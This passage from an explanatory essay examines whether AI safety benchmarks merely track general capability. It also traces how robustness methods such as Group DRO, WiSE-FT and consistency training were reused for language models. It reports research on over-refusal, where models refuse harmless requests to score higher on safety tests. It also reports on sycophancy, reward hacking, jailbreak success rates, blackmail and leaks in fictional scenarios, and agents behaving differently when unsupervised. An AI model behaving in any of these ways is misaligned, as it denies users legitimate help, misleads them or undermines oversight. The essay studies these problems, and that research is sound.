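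The Brier score's refinement term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, whether or not its confidence is appropriate. A hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. A second model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 99% confidence is overconfident, but its Brier score is $0.09^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.098$. The overconfident model therefore ranks first by Brier score and second by RMS calibration error.

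The separation is not always so clear. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, RMS calibration error had a correlation of 47.9% with accuracy among chat models, which is above the threshold Ren and colleagues set for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after they rescaled each model's confidence. Still, the example shows that whether calibration is a safety problem or a capability problem depends on the metric. Ren and colleagues add that the Brier score works well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy then stays roughly the same.

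### How this differs from effective robustness

Taori and colleagues had also wanted to account for general ability, but they used effective robustness to assess models, whereas Ren and colleagues use capabilities correlations to assess benchmarks. Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary models fall close to a line, so that an exceptional model stands out, but Ren and colleagues treat the same close relationship as a reason to distrust the benchmark.

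ImageNetV2 ranks models almost exactly as ImageNet does, so it would presumably fail the capabilities test. Yet researchers could see how far CLIP differed from earlier classifiers by using test sets of this kind. A correlation over dozens of networks changes only a little when one of them is exceptional, so a benchmark can correlate very highly with capabilities and still reveal the one model that does something new.

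Ren and colleagues considered this kind of correction but did not trust researchers to keep applying it. Hendrycks and Dietterich had offered a measure of corruption robustness that accounted for accuracy on clean images, but Ren and colleagues say later work drifted back to uncorrected scores. They cite the CLIP paper as an example, which is unfair because Radford and colleagues did report effective robustness. But the general complaint is reasonable. For example, a single "robustness" average was reported for Meta's Perception Encoder.

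They would prefer benchmarks that already correct for general capability, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term. It is hard to see how to do this for accuracy under distribution shift, because recognising a teapot on its side will always require the ability to recognise teapots.

### The "Bitter Lesson" argument

The study's practical advice is based on "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that AI methods that can use more computing power keep outperforming those designed for a fixed amount. Ren and colleagues found that capability scores closely follow the computing power used in training, with a correlation of 96.5% for models without chat training. If a safety property rises with capability, developers will therefore improve it simply by making their models more capable. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers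 to spend their limited time and money on properties that scale does not improve.

By this reasoning, jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to them, both deserve attention. More capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic, with a correlation of −66.8%. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied the study, gives another reason to act soon. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, safety work may receive only a small share of the computing power, and using that share to make models more intelligent would waste it.

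The argument also implies that a training method succeeds if it raises a benchmark's correlation with general capability. A low correlation points to a problem that scaling is not solving, and a method that raises it succeeds because further scaling will then solve the rest of the problem. One test in the study measures whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. Its correlation was −19.6% for models without chat training and 40.4% for chat models, so something in the additional training made more capable models tend to score better.

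If robustness researchers had followed this advice in 2019, they would have concentrated on adversarial attacks and left unusual photographs to the people building bigger models. In hindsight that would have been sensible, but they probably could not have known it from correlations. Taori and colleagues had such correlations in 2020 and still expected that progress would need new algorithms.

An early correlation between ImageNet-A scores and general capability would have been misleading, because the weaker networks' near-chance scores barely correlate with anything. A test can look independent of capability simply because it is too hard for every available model. The post concedes a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models than among later ones. It predicts the same pattern for sycophancy.

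### Objections and replies

A reader of the post objected that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety work. A correlation between capability and safety scores may therefore reflect developers' choices, and would change if those choices did. For example, if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, more capable models would start to score as safer on benchmarks of weapons knowledge. Anyone who wanted a low correlation could also get one by choosing which models to include.

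One author largely agreed, replying that correlations do not show causes and that they depend on the models and the capability benchmarks. The authors do not expect the correlations to hold for every future model, but regard them as a practical starting point for guessing which problems will persist. The author who replied thinks the method makes most sense when all the models have had the same kind of training or belong to the same family.

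The study's correlations depend heavily on which models are tested and which capabilities are measured. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation with general capability is −31.4% among chat models but −79.2% among models without chat training. When Ren and colleagues split their general capability score into parts, AdvGLUE had a correlation of 70.8% with knowledge, 59.9% with common sense and 37.0% with mathematics. Judged against mathematics alone, AdvGLUE would fall below the 40% threshold.

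The two versions of the paper also differ on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that measures power-seeking. One version gives a correlation of −46.1%, and the conference version gives 0.46. The sizes are so similar that the direction counted as safe probably changed between versions, but more capable models seek more power according to one version and less according to the other.

Another reader pointed out that a rank correlation ignores how much the scores differ. If the best and worst models are one point apart, nobody can advertise the difference as a breakthrough, even if capability determines the order perfectly. The author who replied agreed that the variation in scores also matters, and said the team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure.

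A low correlation is not evidence of quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark may contain too few questions to detect progress, or it may measure something irrelevant. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.77 and −0.67). A model can therefore improve its HarmBench score by refusing more of everything, without becoming more capable and perhaps without becoming much safer.

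A property that correlates highly with general capability can still be important. The conference version stresses that properties that improve with scale are still worth measuring, partly because they may improve without ever being good enough.

### Newer models

The strongest models in the 2024 study, such as Llama-3 70B, are now far behind today's best models. Later studies use other models and mostly other safety tests, so they cannot show directly whether the original correlations have changed.

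Later evidence supports the idea of a general capability score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten widely used benchmarks across 156 models. Safety scores are harder to reduce to one number. In the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that capability benchmarks for the same concept rank models consistently, while safety benchmarks for the same concept do not. According to the study, this inconsistency need not be a sign of bad design, since a concept such as safety may have many dimensions.

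The link between capability and safe behaviour looks weak in most recent work. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures unsafe tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity, reported a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was among the least safe models, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated and was much safer.

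Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, provide the most careful comparison. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, then added more models to check whether their first results held.

| Correlation with capability | First 21 models | Enlarged set of 40 or 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |

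Both figures moved towards "more capable is safer", but the uncertainty is too large to distinguish either change from zero. Small samples can also mislead. In the same study, two safety benchmarks appeared to conflict among the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

Wang and colleagues also found a close parallel to the calibration result in R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. When they scored the models' answers by accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe cases, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71. When they scored the same answers only by how often the models recognised safe actions as safe, the correlation was 0.16.

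Pooling data can also create a correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed the averages for each model and each language, so a model that was unusually good at a particular language was not unusually safe in it.

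Slight evidence suggests that the old test sets for image classifiers now differ in how closely they track general ability. Among the four encoders in the DINOv3 comparison, the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy is 0.8 for ImageNet-A but 0 for ImageNet-C. Four models are far too few to settle the question, but the result is some reason not to assume that ImageNet-C has become just another measure of general ability.

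### What safety benchmarks test today

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and 89% use a fixed dataset. Models could become familiar with those fixed datasets, as they did with sketches and renditions. The review's ten recommendations do not include reporting a benchmark's correlation with capability, which is the main request in *Safetywashing*.

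The two papers disagree about distribution shift. Yu and colleagues list it among the well-documented problems from robustness research that safety evaluations seldom cover, and they want safety researchers to take it up again. Ren and colleagues would leave it to scaling where scaling works. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with which problems researchers should try to solve, and Yu and colleagues with what people who deploy a model should be able to learn from a benchmark. A company about to put a self-driving car on snowy roads needs to know how its current model handles snow, even if next year's model will handle it better without help from safety researchers.

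## Robustness methods that found new uses

A training method can do poorly at its original purpose and still be useful for another. DomainBed and WILDS measured only whether a method made models more accurate on shifted data, so they could not detect other uses. Group DRO, weight averaging and consistency training all appear in work on foundation models. If older robustness methods did well there, the claim that the evaluations stayed useful longer than the methods would need qualifying.

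A method survived the shift to foundation models only if it was invented before them. If the people who later used an idea never mention the earlier work, they may have thought of it themselves.

### Group DRO and the choice of training text

Developers train language models on a mixture of sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, and have to decide how much of each to use. The Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, came with proportions that its makers had chosen by judgement. Testing many alternatives on full-sized models would be very expensive. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used Group DRO to find better proportions with small models. Their procedure has three steps:

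1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default proportions.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with Group DRO, treating each source as a group. Record the weights that the algorithm gives to the sources.
3. Set both small models aside and train a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way, on text sampled according to those weights.

Ordinary Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. For text this would be a mistake, because some sources are hard to predict however long a model trains on them. Xie and colleagues therefore used the excess loss, the amount by which the proxy does worse than the reference model. If $L_i(\theta)$ is the proxy's average loss per token on source $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that source, the objective is

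$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i \big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\text{ref})\big].$$

At each training step, the algorithm measures the excess loss $\lambda_i$ on every source, counting negative values as zero, and updates the weights:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i\, e^{\eta\lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{\eta\lambda_j}}.$$

Suppose two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the value in the paper, their weights become 57% and 43%. A small correction stops any weight from reaching zero. The final proportions are the weights averaged over all steps.

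On the Pile, this method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of PubMed Central's biomedical articles from 10.7% to 0.5%. The large model scored 6.5 points higher on average over five language tasks than one trained on the default proportions, and matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those it had seen less of. Training the two small models took 8% as much computing power as training the large one.

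Xie and colleagues credit Group DRO, along with a 2019 version for language models that also compared losses with a reference model. Group DRO came from work on classifiers, so this is a new use for an older robustness algorithm. It also avoids the expense of labeling groups, which is a drawback with photographs of birds or faces, because whoever compiles a text collection already knows where each document came from.

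Group DRO was meant to produce a robust model, but Xie and colleagues kept only the source weights and discarded the model. At one billion parameters, the discarded model predicted all 22 sources worse than a plainly trained model of the same size. Its source weights also helped the 8-billion-parameter model less than those from the 280-million-parameter proxy. Xie and colleagues suspected that the Group DRO optimizer works less well for larger models.

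Later studies found smaller and less reliable gains. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models with one billion parameters on the 17 Pile sources still available without copyright problems. DoReMi's published weights averaged 46.8 on 14 tasks, compared with 45.1 for the default proportions, but a model trained only on the Pile's general web text also scored 46.8. Liu and colleagues had to rescale the published weights to allow for the missing sources, which may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage. Their own method scored 47.3 and needed about a tenth as much computing power as DoReMi to find its proportions.

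Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported less favorable results in *Aioli*. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and compared each method with giving every source an equal share. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DoReMi beat equal shares on three combinations and lost on the other three. On a mixture of web text, code and Wikipedia, it raised perplexity by 6.9 points from a baseline of 41.6. None of the other existing methods beat equal shares on all six combinations either.

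Liang, Zhao and colleagues (*DataFlex*, 2026) wrote their own version of DoReMi because they could not reproduce results with the original code at their scale. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 30 billion training tokens, their version raised MMLU accuracy from 25.5% to 26.0%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU's four-choice questions, so neither model had learned much that the test could measure. Overall perplexity improved slightly. In a run with about 6 billion tokens, however, DoReMi made predictions worse on code, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange, whereas Xie and colleagues had seen improvement on every kind of text.

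These studies suggest that the result depended on the Pile, whose default proportions left a lot of room for improvement. They do not refute the result, because none of them repeated the experiment with 8 billion parameters.

At least one developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has since chosen a different approach. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute chose the data for its open language model Olmo 3. The method trains many tiny models, each on a different fixed mixture, fits an equation that predicts performance from the proportions, and solves for the best mixture. The number of tiny models grows with the number of sources. For example, 24 sources take about 75 models of 30 million parameters each. Unlike DoReMi, the method also limits how often the large model will see the same text. *Olmix* cites the criticism of how DoReMi updates its weights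 from the Aioli study, which Chen also led, and adds that researchers generally find the newer approach simpler.

*LinMix* (2026) presents the newer approach as the usual way to mix data. DoReMi is still a standard comparison. For example, *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) compares against it and reports that DoReMi's weights can swing widely during training.

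The practice of using small models to choose data for a large one has therefore lasted better than the worst-case objective. This practice did not come from Group DRO; Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that used a small proxy model to select training examples.

### Averaging a model with its fine-tuned version

Fitting CLIP to ImageNet made it more accurate on ImageNet but less robust. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a very simple remedy, which they named WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters of the original model and $\theta_1$ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new model has the parameters

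$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the data the model will face. Trying another value requires no new training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than the original or fine-tuned model.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
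|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 64.7 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 71.1 |

The averaged model beats both the original and the fine-tuned model on all six test sets. This is surprising because averaging the parameters of two networks trained separately from random starting points normally gives a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging apparently works here because fine-tuning starts from the original model and stays in a region where models on the straight line between the two remain accurate. Wortsman and colleagues have no full explanation, but they offer a partial one for the simpler case in which fine-tuning changes only the last layer, where averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two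 models' outputs. The original model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the averaged output usually follows whichever model is more accurate on that kind of image.

Averaging also eases the problem of choosing settings, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had complained about. Models trained with two different learning rates could differ by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift, so no one could have picked the better rate from ImageNet scores alone. After averaging, the choice mattered much less.

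The method also did well in a test by other researchers. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether robustness interventions still work when labelled images are scarce. On iWildCam, the wildlife photographs from WILDS, they trained on 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 images, and on the full set of 129,809. Like Taori and colleagues, they required an intervention to have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. WiSE-FT applied to CLIP was the only intervention that improved robustness significantly at every training-set size.

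| Trained on all of iWildCam | Effective robustness (points) | Relative robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT with CLIP | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Model soups with CLIP | 3.2 | −4.8 |
| LP-FT with CLIP | −3.6 | −6.1 |
| WiSE-FT with MSN | −3.8 | −5.9 |

Model soups average several fine-tuned models, and LP-FT trains the last layer before the rest of the network. MSN is a network pretrained on ImageNet's photographs without their labels. Singh and colleagues measured relative robustness against a plain MSN network in every row, so the figures for CLIP include the effect of switching from MSN to CLIP. That switch alone cannot explain WiSE-FT's success, since model soups and LP-FT also used CLIP and lost accuracy.

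WiSE-FT failed with MSN, which suggests that the method depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because MSN cannot classify anything without further training, so Singh and colleagues had to average two partly trained versions instead. On the tumour slides, WiSE-FT with CLIP again succeeded at every size, but with $\alpha = 1$. This setting uses only the fine-tuned model, so averaging did not contribute to the result.

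WiSE-FT is a weak counterexample to the claim that robustness methods did not last. Wortsman and colleagues released it in September 2021, after CLIP, to solve a problem that CLIP had created. They say it is possible only when the pretrained model can already do the task. Its main ingredient, parameter averaging, is older, but they trace it to decades of work on optimization, not to robustness research.

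They did take their evaluation tools from robustness research, using the five ImageNet test sets in the table and the measure of effective robustness to find the problem and check the solution. Two of them, Rebecca Roelofs and Ludwig Schmidt, had helped to create these tools. The case therefore supports the view that the evaluations lasted, and shows that they led to a useful new method.

Language-model researchers later borrowed WiSE-FT. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) credits Wortsman and colleagues and uses the same formula on models fine-tuned on worked solutions. As this training continues, a model's first answer becomes more accurate but its answers become less varied, so it gains less from several attempts at a problem. Averaging the weights kept much of both the accuracy and the variety. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also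 reached higher accuracy with less data.

### Consistency training against sycophancy

The older form of consistency training asks a model to give the same output for an input $x$ and an altered copy $\tilde{x}$. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss,

$$\text{loss on labelled data} \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the model's two sets of predicted probabilities. The penalty does not involve the correct label, so researchers often used it to learn from unlabelled data. AugMix used it for robustness, with distorted photographs as the altered copies.

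A sycophantic language model can change its answer to a factual question depending on the user's opinion, much as an image classifier can change its answer when a photograph is blurred. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained a model to ignore cues like the user's opinion. They tested nine kinds of bias and found that training against one also reduced the other eight.

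Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to larger models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first have the model answer a clean question, such as what 2 + 2 is. Then they add a remark that the user likes the answer 5, and fine-tune the model to give its own earlier response to the altered question. If $y$ is that response, training minimises

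$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid \text{question with the remark}).$$

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) compares a model's responses to two prompts. Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead. It penalises the squared difference between these activations over the text that both prompts share at the end.

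| Avoids the user's wrong answer (%) | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

For the three Gemma models in the table, BCT left accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions the same or slightly higher. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1%, and BCT reduced sycophancy much less than it did in the Gemma models. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response to another, did better than consistency training on the smallest model, reaching 72.0%. But it made sycophancy worse on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a score of 73.0%.

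BCT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful, with the share falling from 98.1% to 73.1% in one test. Irpan and colleagues had not tried to avoid this, but they expect that adding suitable examples to the training data would prevent it.

They write that their work "descends from a rich lineage of work on *consistency regularization*". The papers they cite include one from 2020 on unlabelled data and one on image networks, but not AugMix. They modelled their method most directly on the 2024 work on biased reasoning. The objective clearly predates its use in chatbots, but it seems to have reached them through research on learning from unlabelled data at least as much as through research on robustness.

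The procedure changed more than the objective did. BCT is ordinary fine-tuning on responses the model wrote itself, with no penalty term comparing two sets of probabilities. ACT is closer to the older form, but it compares activations instead of probabilities. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the comparison to other parts of the network and to more kinds of attack, so researchers are still developing the idea.

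The objective still relies on the old method's main assumption, because consistency helps only if the alteration is irrelevant and the response to the clean input is good. Blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change the correct label, but a user's opinion can be informative, for instance when the user is a doctor describing a patient. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this weakness, in which the model follows cues less but does not learn which ones deserve attention.

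In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly, warning that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026) observed a similar problem in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. The consistency methods they tested reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. Their explanation is that models were sycophantic in much the same way each time, while their reward hacking varied, so training for consistency reinforced sycophancy and suppressed reward hacking. Sycophancy increased most in models without chat training and hardly at all in those with it.

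### Algorithm, objective or idea

Only Group DRO kept its algorithm nearly intact, and its new use has held up least well. Consistency training kept its objective but changed the procedure. WiSE-FT was a new method based on a general idea from optimization. In these cases, the more general parts were reused more successfully, but they were also the least specific to robustness research, since small proxy models, parameter averaging and consistency penalties all had other origins or other uses.

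This makes it harder to say that robustness methods survived, even where something similar is in use. Xie and colleagues did build directly on Group DRO and got a large gain in at least one setting, which rules out the strongest claim, that the methods contributed nothing. The more cautious claim, that the evaluations aged better, mostly holds. A serious counterexample would be a method from before CLIP that developers still use for its original purpose because it improves current models. Group DRO comes closest, but the pretrained text models it helped, such as BERT, are long outdated.

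## Why some research outputs outlast a change of paradigm

After attending a workshop on AI safety in 2018, the computer scientist Jon Gauthier questioned much of the field's technical work. Researchers were trying to specify rewards, prevent side effects and make models generalise safely, and many assumed that their solutions would carry over to far more powerful systems. Gauthier pointed out that engineers might build those systems very differently, and asked whether any kind of research was likely to survive such a change.

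Gauthier used the term "paradigmatic gap" for the risk that a change of paradigm will make a safety problem irrelevant, or leave the problem in place but make the old solution useless. Gauthier illustrated both cases with city horses. New York in the 1890s had over a hundred thousand horses, and their manure helped to spread disease. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. When cars replaced horses, the manure problem disappeared and its solutions lost their value. Collisions continued, but airbags and stop lights have little in common with anything that protected people from runaway horses.

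A change of paradigm can make a research problem less important, or it can make the existing methods for solving it obsolete. Robustness research has examples of both. Getting a network to recognise sketches after training only on photographs matters little to someone who trains on web data, which contain plenty of sketches. Models still fail on unfamiliar inputs, but training methods such as CORAL and DANN are no longer promising ways to prevent this. Measures can remain useful after such a change. Deaths per mile travelled, for example, works as well for cars as for horse-drawn cabs, and without such a measure nobody could say which is safer.

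Several people who read a draft replied that technical safety research might transfer after all. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical work but doubted it about the rest, and listed parts of machine learning that might become obsolete within decades, including reinforcement learning, gradient-based training and the idea that a system optimises one well-defined task. Eight years later, developers still rely on the first two, but a single model now handles many tasks. Gauthier did not list pretraining on uncurated web data, which made so much robustness work obsolete.

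### Counting the assumptions

The simplest explanation is that an output survives a change of paradigm if it depends on few of the assumptions that the change breaks. The table applies this explanation to some outputs of robustness research.

| Output | Known training data? | Labelled domains? | Training from scratch? | After web-scale pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method: CORAL | Only the data it aligns | Yes | No, but it retrains the network | Did worse than CLIP left unchanged |
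| Test set: ImageNet-Sketch | Yes, to show that sketches are new to the model | No | No | Easy to run, but sketches are familiar |
| Measurement rule: allow for standard accuracy | Yes, for a fair baseline | No | No | Useful with a corrected baseline |
| Measurement rule: write fresh test questions | No | No | No | Works for language models |
| Finding: extra data hardly helps under natural shifts | Yes, with ImageNet as the last stage | No | No | False for zero-shot CLIP |
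| Finding: rankings of architectures carry over to new datasets | Yes, the same for every model | No | Yes | Uncertain for web-trained models |

The pattern is roughly what the explanation predicts. Writing fresh questions requires almost nothing of the model and has transferred best.

The more assumptions a research output depends on, the less likely it is to remain valid after a change of paradigm. If each assumption has a 70% chance of surviving the change, independently of the others, an output that needs one has a 70% chance of remaining valid, and an output that needs three has a chance of $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$. Real assumptions are seldom independent, however. Web-scale pretraining, for example, both ended the use of a common training set and made training from scratch too expensive for most researchers.

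The explanation does not cover everything. Even before CLIP, when all of CORAL's assumptions held, CORAL had hardly any advantage over plain training. A change can also make an assumption easier to satisfy, as happened with the group labels that DoReMi needed. Finally, the assumptions that mattered are easy to identify once the outcome is known but, as Gauthier's list shows, hard to identify beforehand.

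### Rankings, scores and unequal preparation

More specifically, Hardt argues that a benchmark's rankings carry over better than its scores. Earlier results on ImageNetV2 suggested the same. Recht and colleagues tested models on one version of it, accepting an answer if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, and none of the thirteen best models moved more than one place in the ranking.

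But ImageNetV2 closely imitates ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but differs in almost everything else. They chose 1,000 classes that are not in ImageNet. For each class, they took 1,000 web images whose captions resembled its dictionary definition, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known architectures, ranging from AlexNet to vision Transformers, from scratch with the same tuning budget for each.

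The nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 57% for AlexNet to 85% for the best model on ImageNet, and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. On both datasets, the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet. Salaudeen and Hardt infer that the field might have developed much the same architectures if it had competed on a quite different dataset. However, they chose architectures partly for their popularity. An architecture that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become popular, so the sample may be biased towards architectures that also work on other datasets.

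The experiment also gave every architecture the same training data, which nobody can do with language models that are already trained. Some developers train heavily on material that resembles a benchmark's questions, though not necessarily on the questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this preparation can explain why one family of models seems better than another. They propose fine-tuning all the models on the same relevant data before testing them.

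*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compares how 24 benchmarks rank 61 models before and after equal fine-tuning. For the models as released, the average Kendall's $\tau$ between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, which means that the benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs of models. After fine-tuning, the average $\tau$ was 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had looked like an outlier, but its average $\tau$ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

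In effect, the remedy recreates a condition that ImageNet researchers already had. However, the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuning requires access that developers of commercial models may not give. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adds that the result can depend heavily on which data the evaluators choose, especially for reasoning tasks. For example, the training questions supplied with MMLU concentrate on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge.

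Equal preparation might also improve developers' behaviour. *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that, with current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. If models are tuned before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks models by their underlying quality.

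In safety testing, however, fine-tuning changes what is being tested. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a measure of a model's potential, and they still recommend direct testing for models that are ready to deploy. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack needs to test the version people will use.

### Two safety projects from 2017

Robustness research is only one case. Two projects from 2017 make a convenient second comparison because one produced a method and the other a benchmark, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on both.

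The method was learning from human preferences. In reinforcement learning, a system (usually called an agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. But nobody knows how to write a reward function for "a good backflip". Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge the behaviour instead. Three processes run side by side:

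1. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm trains it to increase its predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and supplies the predicted reward.

If $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ is the predicted reward for taking action $a_t$ after observing $o_t$, the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

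$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Clips with total rewards of 2 and 1, for instance, give a probability of 73%. The formula comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

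Language models later replaced the game-playing agents, and written answers replaced the clips. A typical recipe now starts by fine-tuning a pretrained model on good example answers. Developers then fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, and train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

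where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises the model $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward model. In July 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) called this "the dominant paradigm" for aligning language models with human preferences, and it described the same Bradley–Terry model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also covers direct preference optimization, which drops the separate reward model but keeps the comparisons.

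Learning from human preferences is a safety method that outlasted a change of paradigm and became more important because of it, so evaluations do not always outlast methods. Its survival fits the view that research lasts when it depends on few assumptions. The method requires people to be able to recognise the better of two outputs, whether those are somersaults or essays. It does not require labelled domains or knowledge of the model's pretraining data.

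The benchmark was *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Gauthier had quoted from as an example of research that relies on today's solutions still being relevant later. It consists of grids of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right to reach a goal. The grids illustrate eight problems, such as avoiding irreversible side effects, allowing interruptions, and behaving the same way when no supervisor is present. The agent sees a reward $R$, but the researchers judge the agent by a hidden performance function $R^*$, which also takes safety into account. The two functions are the same in the robustness problems but differ in the specification problems.

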